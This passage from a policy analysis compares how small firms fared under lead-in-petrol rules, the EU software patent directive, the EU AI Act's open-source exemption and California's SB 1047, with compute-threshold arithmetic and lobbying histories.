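Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon joined the case on the EPA's side, as did two environmental groups and a consumer organisation. The large refiners had been meeting the strict limit since 1980 and had an obvious interest in making their competitors meet it too. This is the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists that Yandle describes, although the evidence on lead was strong enough that the rule hardly depended on the alliance. United Refining, which had counted as small under the old definition but not under the new one, also sided with the EPA. It had lost the special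 limit itself and supported ending it for others.

The Task Force argued that small refineries were mostly in the countryside and did little harm to city children. The judges replied that, by the Task Force's own figures, small refineries sold 23% of their output directly in urban areas and another 16% to pipelines that served distant ones, so at least 39% ended up in cities. Judge Patricia Wald wrote that the small refiners were in effect asking for a subsidy, in the form of permission to "spew more lead into the air than their competitors", and the court upheld the uniform limit.

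They did win a smaller point. The EPA had promised them time to prepare, but then imposed an interim limit of 1.90 grams with two days' notice. The court struck down that limit, and the EPA restored the old sliding scale until July, which gave them about five more months.

The rule also let refiners trade lead credits, which removed much of the case for a looser limit. A refiner that used less than 1.10 grams of lead per gallon could sell the difference to one that used more. For example, a small refinery making 200,000 gallons of leaded petrol a day with 2.10 grams in each gallon would be 1 gram per gallon over the limit and need credits for 200,000 grams a day. The EPA expected credits to cost about one cent a gram, so the refinery would pay about $2,000 a day, or one cent a gallon. The court thought a credit market was likely to develop because refiners already traded blending ingredients,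 but that it would take longer than two days.

In 1985 the EPA again cut the permitted amount of lead significantly, as Judge Silberman of the same court noted in a 1987 opinion. The small refiners gained time, since they did not have to meet the common limit until almost three years after the large refiners had reached 0.5 grams, and ten years after the first rules.

This extra time harmed people's health. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners cut their use of lead by about half, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 16 micrograms per decilitre to less than 10. When the EPA wrote its first rules in 1973, it had shown only a significant risk that lead from petrol was harmful. By 1983, the D.C. Circuit called the evidence that it poisoned young children compelling. Callander's argument about late regulation doesn't fit the small refiners, whose political position weakened as the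 evidence improved. This may be because they had few allies and the large refiners no longer shared their interest.

### Acting on the makers of the additive

Only a handful of companies, such as Ethyl Corporation, made the lead additive that hundreds of refineries bought. The EPA put its limits on the refineries, but it could have tried to cap these companies' total sales of the additive instead. The law let the EPA regulate fuel additives, and even prohibit one if it first found that refiners would not replace it with something equally dangerous. The D.C. Circuit thought the health evidence by 1983 would have justified banning lead from petrol entirely.

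A cap would have been easier to enforce, since the EPA would have had to check the sales of a few factories rather than the petrol from hundreds of refineries. It would also have spared the agency the repeated difficulties of defining a small refinery. The agency worried that some refineries would cut production to 10,000 barrels a day to qualify as small, and that large refiners would sell off small plants whose new owners could then use more lead. It wrote clauses against both tactics, but the court threw out the one on sell-offs for lack of notice.

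Small refiners would still have paid under a cap, and perhaps paid more. If scarcity had raised the additive's price by one cent a gram, a refinery that used 2.10 grams a gallon would have paid an extra 2.1 cents a gallon. Under the credit scheme it paid one cent, because it needed credits only for the lead above the limit. Most of the difference would have gone to the additive makers as profit, unless the government auctioned the right to sell. Small refiners could then have asked Congress for a reserved supply at the old price, so a cap might not have ended the argument over special treatment.

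The additive makers would also have been difficult opponents. Ethyl Corporation challenged the 1973 rules, and a first panel of judges sided with the challengers, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The full court upheld the rules in 1976. But these companies were already fighting the EPA, because every limit on the refineries also reduced their sales. Regulating them directly would have added little to the opposition, and it would have given small refiners no separate limit to defend. AI regulators have a similar choice, because nearly every developer depends on a few chip suppliers.

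### Software patents

Writing software requires no scarce materials, so a law about it applies to anyone with a computer. In 2002 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed a directive on patents for "computer-implemented inventions". Copyright protects the text of a program, but a patent can cover the method, so a programmer may infringe a patent without copying anything or knowing the patent exists. Small firms and free-software developers thought copyright protected them well enough and feared the legal costs. Big software companies replied that patents would encourage research spending.

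Unlike a safety rule, the directive would have imposed costs through lawsuits by patent holders rather than through a regulator. A small firm could also own patents as well as infringe them. The burden was not entirely new, because the European Patent Office was already granting many patents related to software, although the treaty that established the office excludes computer programs "as such". The Commission claimed that it only wanted to clarify the law and remove differences between countries.

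Opposition had started well before the proposal. *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe* (Leifeld and Haunss, 2012) gives the most detailed account. The Commission's online consultation received 1,450 replies in two months, and 91% of them opposed software patents. Thousands of people, organisations and firms signed a petition, and campaigners set up the Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII) to organise the resistance. The main lobby for the directive was EICTA, a trade association whose members included Microsoft, IBM, Nokia and Siemens.

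The Commission ignored the critical replies, but the European Parliament followed the opponents' arguments at its first reading and passed amendments that practically reversed the directive. Bodoni, in *EU software patent law ambitions finally over*, says there were more than 70 amendments and attributes them to the lobbying against the proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then removed almost all of them. In February 2005 the Commission also refused to restart the process, according to FFII's *European Parliament says No to software patents* (2005).

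The Parliament voted for the second time on 6 July 2005 and rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. Banks (2005) reported in the newspaper European Voice that the Parliament had never before rejected a draft law at second reading.

Leifeld and Haunss conclude that the opponents' dominance of the public debate was a key reason why most members voted no. They collected 338 arguments for or against the directive from 124 newspaper articles in Germany, Britain, France and Poland. Opponents led on the most important points. Of the arguments about the competitiveness of small firms, 41 were against the directive and 14 in favour, and of those about monopolies, 23 were against and one was in favour. Opponents also repeated one another's arguments more consistently, and in the final phase newspapers quoted 36 people and organisations on their side and 26 on the other.

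But newspaper articles reveal little about private lobbying, and Leifeld and Haunss concede that they may not be able to measure how much the debate influenced any one member. Their explanation also fits the first reading better than the final vote. If the opponents had controlled the Parliament in July 2005, they would presumably have restored their amendments instead of giving up the whole directive.

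They probably didn't have the votes. In June the responsible committee had broadly approved the Council's text, by 16 votes to 10, according to the European Parliament. It had rejected most of the amendments from Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister in charge of the file. EICTA called this "a step in the right direction", as Agence Europe's *MEPs reject most of rapporteur Rocard's amendments on computer-developed inventions* reported. The FFII complained that the committee had left the Council's text largely unchanged.

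But industry couldn't be sure of winning in the full Parliament either. Two days before the vote, the heads of Alcatel, Ericsson, Nokia, Philips and Siemens wrote to European leaders asking them to reject the amendments Rocard had reintroduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*. Under EU procedure, the Council's text would become law unless an absolute majority of all 732 members voted to amend or reject it. Having no directive was a safe second choice for both sides, because the campaigners risked getting the Council's text if their amendments fell short, and the large firms risked a law that narrowed their patents if the amendments passed.

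Rocard said much the same before the vote. The European Parliament's official summary, *Patent law* (2005), records him saying that members were split fifty-fifty and that every political group had chosen rejection over the risk of a result it couldn't accept. Afterwards EICTA praised a "wise decision" that had saved industry from a law that could have narrowed patents. Pat Cox, a former president of the Parliament who was advising EICTA, told Rettman (2005), in *Software bill better off in bin, Pat Cox says*, that he would have fought for this outcome even as an elected member. The chief executives' letter shows that they already feared amendments before the vote, so EICTA's relief wasn't just the pleasure losers sometimes claim to feel. The Free Software Foundation Europe, on the other side, described rejection as the last realistic option.

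The day before the vote, Rocard spoke of "collective anger throughout the Parliament" at how the Commission and the Council had handled the directive. This anger may help explain why the majority was so large, but it can't be the main reason for the rejection, because angry members could equally have voted to restore their own amendments.

Even if the rival explanation is right, small firms and free-software developers deserve a good deal of the credit for the deadlock, though not for all 648 votes. Large firms had supported a directive for years and came to prefer none only because it might have included the amendments that the campaign had won at first reading. The large firms' money also mattered. Leifeld and Haunss cite an estimate that the software industry spent €4 million in the final phase, and they think this may have saved the industry from a directive that clearly prohibited software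 patents. They also warn that the difference in resources between the two sides may have been less clear than it looked.

The campaigners' victory was also limited, because they stopped the EU from writing the patent office's practice into law without ending the practice itself. Bodoni quotes a patent lawyer, John Collins, who described the position as "back to square one" and expected software patenting to go on as before.

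### Customers, large firms and the default

The supplement makers' biggest advantage was their customers. Millions of people took the pills and expected to lose them, and they could put pressure on every member of Congress. The small refiners' customers had little reason to care which refinery their petrol came from, and the doctors who took part in the petrol dispute sided with the EPA. In the software patent dispute, programmers and small firms made up most of the opposition. They could win a public argument about small business but couldn't get their own text through the Council.

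The large firms' positions mattered just as much. GNC wanted the same law as the small health-food shops and paid for much of the campaign. Exxon and Texaco wanted small refiners to lose their special limit, and EICTA ended up wanting the same vote as the free-software movement, for the opposite reason. No serious split among the large firms decided any of the three cases. AI could be different because some of the largest developers publish their models' weights and others keep them private. Small developers may therefore find wealthy allies on some questions but not others.

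Few companies supplied the lead additive, but this made less difference than it might have because the EPA never capped that supply. The agency spent a decade adjusting limits by refinery size, then had to defend its definition of a small refinery in court.

The result also depended on what would happen if no new measure passed. Rejecting the patents directive left the existing law in place, which both sides could accept. The small refiners' relief ended on a fixed date, so they had to win it again in 1982, when the evidence against lead was much stronger than in 1977. Supplement makers also faced a deadline, at the end of 1993, and overcame it with a new statute whose main protections had no end date.

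## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act went through the same three institutions as the software patents directive but, unlike the directive, became law. It exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork but leaves them with other duties, and the exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. Non-profits and hosting companies had asked for a similar exemption on behalf of small developers. A French start-up and three governments were pressing for lighter rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each group influenced the result.

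### How open-source models came under the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Most duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a developer who only published a model had no obligations unless someone built it into such a system. EleutherAI is a non-profit that began as a group of volunteers training open language models.

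As holder of the Council's six-month presidency, Slovenia wrote a compromise draft of the Act. It confirmed that general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, was outside the rules, whether or not it was open source, until someone used it for a high-risk purpose. *AI Act and Open Source*, a log of the negotiations by the think tank Open Future, quotes an early objection from Lilian Edwards, who was writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute. She complained that the draft placed the duties on the customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of on the companies themselves, although the customers could neither see the training data nor make the supplier change anything.

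After France took over the Council presidency, it reversed the approach in May 2022. Its draft covered general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the draft included open-source systems. A volunteer who published a language model could therefore have had legal duties because someone else might use it to screen job applicants.

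The loudest objections came from large organisations. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a letter from software industry associations, warned that the French text would severely harm open-source development. But the associations wanted the Act to exclude all general-purpose AI, which would have helped companies selling closed models at least as much as any volunteer developer. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called the effect on open source "unknown" and asked for an impact assessment. The American government also objected, arguing that suppliers of general-purpose AI often can't see how customers use it.

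Ten civil-society groups, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted the Act to cover developers. They wrote that only a handful of companies made general-purpose AI and that all of them had enormous resources. Open-source groups disputed this claim, which would have meant that there were no small developers to protect.

The Czech presidency softened the French draft by leaving the Commission to work out the duties later, after an impact assessment. Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council adopted that version on 6 December 2022. It delayed the duties but did not exempt anyone from them. Creative Commons, in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), asked instead that open-source developers supply information to the people who use their models, without being held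 responsible for what those people do.

### An exemption without the important models

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council's vote, and the models behind such products became the main subject in the Parliament. Parliament's negotiators created a category of "foundation models", trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and gave their developers separate duties in a new Article 28b.

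The Parliament also wrote the first explicit exemption for open source in its June 2023 amendments, later published in the EU's official journal (European Parliament, 2024). Under these amendments, the Act would not apply to free and open-source components unless someone supplied them as part of a high-risk, prohibited or otherwise regulated system. Uploading a component to a public repository would not count as placing it on the market, but charging for it, selling technical support or using it to draw people to a paid platform might. The Parliament encouraged developers to publish model cards but would not require them to help the companies that built on their work.

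The exemption did not cover foundation models. Eight organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and Wikimedia, had asked the negotiators to remove that restriction. More than 50 researchers backed an AI Now Institute brief opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. The Parliament kept the restriction and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

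In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller doubted that the exemption covered anything that worked by itself. He also found a contradiction between Article 28b, which applied to foundation models under open-source licences, and the introductory recitals, under which putting components in a repository did not count as placing them on the market. A developer who only uploaded weights therefore couldn't tell whether the article's duties applied. Keller thought few companies except the very largest could meet those duties.

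### What a volunteer project could not do

In July 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets, set out their objections in a position paper that EleutherAI hosts. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, presented the case as one for individual developers and non-profit researchers in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*.

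The paper is more persuasive than most lobbying because it goes through Article 28b clause by clause. The worst obstacle was the requirement for a quality management system, which usually presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project has neither. Another clause required developers to measure the resources used in training, but volunteers usually train on someone else's machines, and EleutherAI reported that its own cloud providers treated some of this information as proprietary. Developers would also have had to keep documents for ten years, and EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as an informal group with no legal existence. The signatories' objection to outside auditors was weaker, since the clause might not have required a paid specialist.

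BigScience, one of the large volunteer projects, brought together more than 1,200 researchers to train a multilingual model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The signatories counted several hundred open models that met the Parliament's definition.

They proposed two levels of duties. Every foundation model put into service or on the market would need documentation, data governance and a risk assessment. The heavier duties would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by a new AI Office. Publishing a model in a repository would not by itself trigger either level of duties.

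### The final negotiations

The Commission suggested something similar during talks with the Parliament and the Council on 2 and 3 October 2023. All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and the most significant ones might also face outside audits. Officials had not decided which models would count as most significant, but one said that size could be a criterion. Open Future noted the resemblance to the July paper. It was not a neutral judge, since it had helped write that paper, but the paper did come first.

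In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral, a Paris start-up that had published the weights of its first model in September, likewise wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. It had raised more than €100 million within weeks of its founding, and one of its founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. Mistral thus had money and access to ministers that a volunteer open-source project would lack.

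The deal of December 2023 rejected self-regulation and put binding duties on all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models with systemic risk. Open-source models were exempt from most of the basic duties. France still objected that the rule on disclosing training data was too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low. It later dropped both objections, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. The Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

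### What the law exempts

The Act has two separate open-source exemptions. One, in Article 2(12), covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. It exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties, for example because they interact with people or generate fake images. A student who publishes a recruitment tool as open source is therefore not exempt if the tool counts as high-risk. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, considers the exemption very limited for this reason.

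Article 53(2) covers the models themselves and matters more to the developers who train them. To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the current legal text. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The table shows the main duties set out in the Act and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

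| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
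| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy requires some technical work, because European law lets copyright owners opt out of having their work mined for data, and developers have to identify and respect these opt-outs. The training summary has to follow an official template. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says many of the required practices are already common, which is optimistic given how few model pages disclose any training data.

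The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer who reaches that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most capable models. These rules apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

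Neither exemption settles what "open source" means. Kazeeva objects that Article 2(12) leaves the term undefined and so encourages companies to release "openish" systems. She suggests that the exemption, which she dates to the December 2023 deal, may have been added too late for anyone to write a definition. But the Parliament had already included an exemption in June, so lack of time is at best part of the reason.

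The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to a developer who charges for commercial use, even if other uses are free, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data only for security. However, the developer can keep the training data private apart from a summary. The exemption therefore covers fewer models than the term "open-weight", because many published models have restrictive licences, but it is much wider than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

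### Who counts as a provider

These duties apply only to the "provider" of a general-purpose model. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission associates that much computing with models of about a billion parameters, which is more than twice the size of the median model downloaded from the Hub in 2025.

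This excludes nearly all small developers before any exemption applies. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be. Even if all 327 were above it, that would be about one for every 6,000 models on the Hub. The comparison is crude, since Epoch's list includes closed models and must miss some open ones. The Commission can also treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

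For informal projects, the guidelines answer one of the questions in the July 2023 paper. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when several groups build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them, though it can be the collaborative itself. A volunteer who coordinates 200 strangers could therefore be the provider, and may not want to be.

Modifiers become providers only if they change a model significantly. The Commission presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

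- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The fine-tuning would have to be 50,000 times as large to reach the threshold. The modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a fixed threshold instead. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this threshold as a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. In the example, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the true figure. A modifier who doesn't know the original compute would therefore face a stricter test,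 and open-source developers are exempt from the documentation that would have to state it. Even the lower threshold hardly matters to a hobbyist, who would have to train on about 700 billion tokens to reach it.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to use a third of the original model's training compute. Developers who reach that threshold must document only their own changes and new training data. However, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they also take on all the systemic-risk duties if the original model had systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

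### Who won the exemption

The evidence of influence is better here than in most cases. The Council's 2022 text and the Parliament's 2023 text both covered open-source models, specific people objected in writing, and the final law is more lenient toward those models. For ordinary models, it drops the requirement for a quality management system, which the July paper called the biggest obstacle, along with the other duties the signatories said a volunteer project couldn't carry out.

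The signatories had asked that uploading a model to a repository never trigger duties, but the Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market. They had also offered to accept documentation and a risk assessment for models that did reach the market. The law requires neither for an ordinary open-source model, so someone evidently wanted lighter duties than the open-source coalition was prepared to accept.

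The obvious candidates are the three governments and Mistral. In the weeks before the deal, they were pressing for rules with almost no binding duties, and an exemption for open source was an easy concession to make to them. It was also useful to Mistral, which had just released an open model. But they lost the argument for self-regulation, and both of France's final objections failed. The threshold probably mattered more to Mistral than the exemption did, since a company that hopes to rival OpenAI must expect to train models above 10^25 FLOP.

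Open Future had proposed two levels of duties in May and the Commission had raised the idea in October, so it can't have come from the November campaign. The governments didn't invent an exemption for open source either, because the Parliament's text already had one. Most likely, the non-profits and hosts supplied the design, and the governments made the lower level of duties lighter than it would otherwise have been. Minutes of the December negotiations could disprove the claim about the governments.

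Individual small developers did very little of the lobbying for the exemption. Most were never going to be covered by the rules on models, and the Commission's first proposal did not regulate them either. The developers with a real stake were a few groups that trained large models without a large company's money, such as EleutherAI and LAION. They were few enough to organise, and Hugging Face and GitHub had a strong reason to help because their businesses depend on people publishing models and code. This fits Mancur Olson's argument that small groups whose members each have a large stake organise more easily than large groups.

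### The gap in safety

Critics say the exemption removes responsibility from the people who know most about a model. The AI Now brief argued that developers make the decisions about data and design, and that rules that apply only to the finished product let them profit from it without any responsibility. Seger and colleagues, whom Kazeeva cites for the opposing case, expect that as models improve, publishing them will help attackers more than defenders.

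Creative Commons gave the usual reply that duties should follow control. An open-source developer can't supervise a stranger who downloads its model, so the company that puts the model into a product should be responsible for that product. This is a good reason not to make EleutherAI answer for someone else's recruitment software, but it doesn't explain why EleutherAI should be exempt from the documentation duty, because a developer fully controls whether it records how it trained and tested a model. The case for dropping that duty has to rest on the burden of compliance, which the coalition itself had been willing to accept for models on the market.

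The missing documents also affect other small firms. A start-up that builds a high-risk product on an open model must meet the Act's requirements for that product, but the model's developer doesn't have to give it any documentation beyond what is already public. Edwards had made the same complaint about Slovenia's draft, where the beneficiaries were companies like Google and Microsoft. Because the weights are open, the start-up can test the model as much as it likes, but the weights don't reveal what was in the training data. The Act gives the same exemption to models with published training data and to those with only published weights and code, although Kazeeva quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that the former are more secure.

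The compute test for modifiers leaves a more worrying gap. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so someone who trains a powerful model to stop refusing dangerous requests will almost never count as a provider or have a provider's duty to report anything. The original developer must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model above 10^25 FLOP, even if it publishes the weights, and could in principle test how easily others can undo the safeguards. Compute is the wrong measure for this problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the few dangerous modifications would also cover thousands of harmless fine-tunes.

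Below 10^25 FLOP, neither open nor closed models have to undergo a safety assessment unless the Commission designates them. The exemption reduces safety only slightly below this threshold, because the paperwork it removes does not test for dangerous abilities.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. For the first year, its AI Office promised to work with companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice and not to penalise them for incomplete compliance. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only two months, too short a time to show whether it will pursue a small open-source developer over a missing training summary. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for much of what is on the Hub the question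 will not arise until then.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the exemption for open-source models in Article 53. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, which helps small firms that build these systems. Firms that publish them as open source benefit too, because Article 2(12) never exempted high-risk systems.

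## California's SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

The EU's law covers open-source developers but exempts most of them from the paperwork. California's SB 1047 instead set a threshold so high that small developers would hardly ever reach it, yet opponents campaigned against it in their name much more loudly than in the EU. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois then adopted similar laws. Almost no small developer would have had duties under any of the four, so the argument was mostly about what large developers might stop giving them.

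### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. It dealt with "critical harms", such as a biological attack that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put most of the duties on the developer of a "covered model", meaning a very large and expensive one.

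Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that also covered what other people might later do to the model. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

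The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The state could also seek damages, which could be far larger.

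The bill also had some provisions for smaller developers. One of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models would have gone to a member of the open-source community, and the state would have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, intended for start-ups and academics. The bill would also have required operators of large data centres to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

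### Who would have had to comply

A covered model was one whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model of the time, fell below it. Training that model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

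Modifiers had their own threshold. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Suppose a hobbyist had fine-tuned a covered model with 500 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

- Compute: 6 × 500 billion × 100 million = 3 × 10^20 FLOP.
- Cost, if $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP: about $300.
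- Extra training needed to reach the threshold: 100,000 times as much, for about $30 million.

So the bill could not have covered a hobbyist directly. It could have covered a start-up that spent more than $100 million on one training run, or more than $10 million adapting someone else's covered model, and a few heavily funded companies might have done that. But a typical company in Y Combinator, the accelerator that organised many of the founders who opposed the bill, starts with $500,000 from the programme.

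Officials couldn't have extended SB 1047 to small developers later. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but the bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune, with those amounts adjusted only for inflation.

Founders had better reason to worry in the spring of 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes a version of the bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well. Because training gets cheaper every year, a start-up might be able to match a 2024 frontier model for a few million dollars by the end of the decade. A draft summarised by the bill tracker LegiPlex offered a "limited duty exemption", but developers had to decide for themselves, before training, whether their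 models qualified.

The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that by July the definition included the $100 million test. This is fairly good evidence that small developers influenced the text, since an earlier draft could have covered them and, after they objected, the next draft excluded them. But Wiener said throughout that he was aiming at the largest developers, so the amendment may only have clarified his intention.

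### Liability for someone else's version

After that change, the main objection was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly. If a stranger modified a future Llama model and used it in an attack, the state might sue Meta. Since Meta couldn't control the copies, its safest choice would be to stop publishing weights. A company that sells access to a closed model has revenue to offset its legal risk, but Meta gave its models away. If Meta stopped publishing, start-ups that built on its models would lose them, even though the bill imposed no duties on them.

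The amendments dealt with part of this objection. The duties to shut a model down and report incidents applied only to copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used enough compute to fine-tune a model took over responsibility for the result. Legislators also replaced the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, which is closer to ordinary negligence law. They dropped possible perjury charges for false statements.

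However, developers were still responsible for copies outside their control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could hold companies liable for models "they directly control", but the final text put no such limit on the duty of care. Developers had to take reasonable care to stop modified versions from causing critical harm, and the bill counted releasing a model as one way a developer could cause that harm. It also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so Meta couldn't have written a licence that made modifiers pay. Courts would have compared a developer's safety plan with those of companies with similar models. An open-weight developer might have compared badly because, unlike closed rivals, it can't watch for misuse.

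The bill's definition of a derivative makes the position less clear. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, this excluded the hobbyist's $300 version. That may have been a drafting mistake, and Meta's lawyers could hardly have relied on it. The bill also applied to harm that the original model had materially enabled, and the safety plan it required had to cover every kind of modification, including the removal of safeguards.

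The risk to a careful developer was still limited. The state would have had to show a lack of reasonable care, and usually mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere would not have counted. If a model made a mass-casualty attack easier, the bill's supporters wanted its weights kept private. The indirect objection therefore depends on whether companies would also have withheld safe models because they couldn't be sure how a court would later judge them. Some probably would have hesitated, but no open-weight model had yet crossed the threshold, so there was no experience to go by.

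### Opponents and supporters

People who would have had to comply with the bill were a small part of the opposition.

| Opponents | What they did | Direct duties as developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up founders | More than 100 signed a letter organised by Y Combinator | Almost none |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Lobbied, wrote to Wiener and campaigned publicly | No, though a few of its companies might have |
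| Meta | Warned that the bill would discourage open-weight releases | Yes, for its future models |
| OpenAI and Google | Sent objections; OpenAI wanted federal rules instead | Yes |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Sent joint comments about the effect on open source | No |
| Academics | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and others argued that it would hurt open research | No |
| Members of Congress | Eight California Democrats asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi criticised the bill | No |

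Founders and professors had the appealing message, and investors and large companies had the money, as Callander's list of political resources would lead one to expect. The two groups also overlapped. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had invested in a start-up that Li founded. The founders may have believed everything in their letter, but signing it took them a few minutes, and small developers did not have to pay for their own campaign.

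The bill's supporters were also varied. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply. Anthropic asked for changes in July and, after getting several, wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

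The bootleggers and Baptists theory fits this case poorly. A safety rule with a $100 million threshold gave large companies little chance to burden small rivals, and three of the largest opposed it. They might have preferred a broader bill, but none of them asked for one.

The bill passed the legislature despite the campaign, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The opponents then needed to persuade only Newsom to block it. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

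### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller and specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for how people would use a model. It would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, but none to a small model used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

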